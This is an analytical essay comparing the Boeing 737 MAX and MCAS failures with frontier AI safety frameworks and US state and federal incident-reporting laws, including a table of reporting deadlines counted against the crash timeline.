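The AI Incident Database lists the crashes, but xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) argued that managing AI risk presents unique challenges compared with fields such as aerospace engineering, because developers can't anticipate all of a model's many and growing uses. The 2026 version keeps the argument but no longer names aerospace.

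The objection is sound within limits. Boeing knew what MCAS was for, which aircraft would carry it and roughly how each flight would go, and it could test a false sensor reading in a simulator, whereas nobody can list every task that customers will give a general-purpose model. The FAA's limits on failure probability also depend on estimating how often a part breaks, and it is much harder to estimate how often a model will make mistakes.

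Still, this is more a reason to worry about AI than a reason to ignore the MAX. Boeing had an easier problem and got it wrong because it assumed that pilots would step in quickly. AI developers make a similar assumption whenever they count on a person to review what a model does. The reviewer may be busy or, like the Lion Air crew, may not understand what is happening.

Both systems of safety rules can also fail if a rating is too low. Boeing's "major" rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. OpenAI's capability tiers determine which safeguards a model gets, so a model in too low a tier would get too little protection even if the company applied its own rules well. To guard against this, OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold whenever the company cannot rule that out. Under such a rule, Boeing should have moved MCAS into the catastrophic class after a test pilot took more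 than ten seconds to respond in 2012.

Investigators could count the dead on the MAX from the passenger lists, but if a model gives slightly worse medical advice to millions of people, the extra deaths may be visible only in statistics, and showing that there were more than 50 could take years. The cost of withdrawal depends on how a company releases its model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in minutes, which is much easier than grounding a fleet, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot recall the copies.

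### What a report would have added

If the state laws had covered MCAS, they would have required Boeing to report the first crash, though their deadlines start at different moments. California's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the 72 hours in Illinois run from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York lowered its fines in the final negotiations but kept its 72-hour rule, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

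Boeing had enough information by 6 November 2018, when it sent airlines its bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. The table counts from that date, which favors the company.

| Deadline | Applies in | Report due | Days left before the Ethiopian crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, if lives are in imminent danger | All three states | 7 November | 123 |
| 72 hours | New York and Illinois | 9 November | 121 |
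| 15 days | California | 21 November | 109 |

Any of these deadlines would have left more than three months to act. The difference between 72 hours and 15 days, which separates California from the other two states, is 12 of the 132 days.

The three state reporting deadlines would not have changed the FAA's decision to let the aircraft keep flying. The FAA already knew of the danger when the earliest report would have been due, on 7 November, because it issued its emergency directive that day. It stood by its decision even after its engineers had forecast more crashes.

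A duty to report would be more useful for AI than it would have been for the MAX. An airliner crash is public within hours, and an international treaty sets out how to investigate it. A model's failure inside a company's systems may leave no public trace, so officials might learn of it only from the developer.

A report under California's act would have less effect than one to the FAA. The FAA could ground an aircraft type by order. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports and may pass them to legislators, the governor, or state and federal agencies, but the act gives it no power to stop a model. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, and the yearly summaries that start in 2027 will be anonymous. Other customers using the same model might therefore hear nothing from the state, whereas in 2018 the airlines at least got an explanation from Boeing.

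The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the power to ground a plane. WLRN reports that the act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending catastrophic risk, a term that covers only the listed kinds of conduct. The secretary's power would therefore probably not apply if a model kept killing people through a plain malfunction, as MCAS did.

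Its reporting rule is wider because it requires no death or injury, so it could cover a case like the Hugging Face hack, which California's rule on loss of control would miss. For the MAX, the equivalent event was the flight of 28 October 2018, whose crew fought MCAS and landed safely. The same aircraft crashed less than eight hours later, so even a 24-hour deadline would have been too long. Boeing would also have had to learn about the flight before it could report it, and the captain gave his incomplete account to his airline.

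Any such duty also depends on agreement about which events count. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, compared the phrase "critical safety incident" with wording in a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after it passed, that law still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

The most useful report about MCAS would have covered the ten-second simulator result, years before either crash. Incident-reporting deadlines would not have applied, since no incident had yet occurred. The laws also require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but a summary of Boeing's would have rated a false activation "major" and omitted the test that undercut that rating.

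An outsider with access to the original documents would have had a better chance. The yearly audits in Illinois will check whether a developer has followed its own safety plan. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the plan itself was adequate. That organisation would have access to unredacted material and would report at least every six months. An organisation with the same access to Boeing could have found the test result in the company's own requirements document for MCAS.
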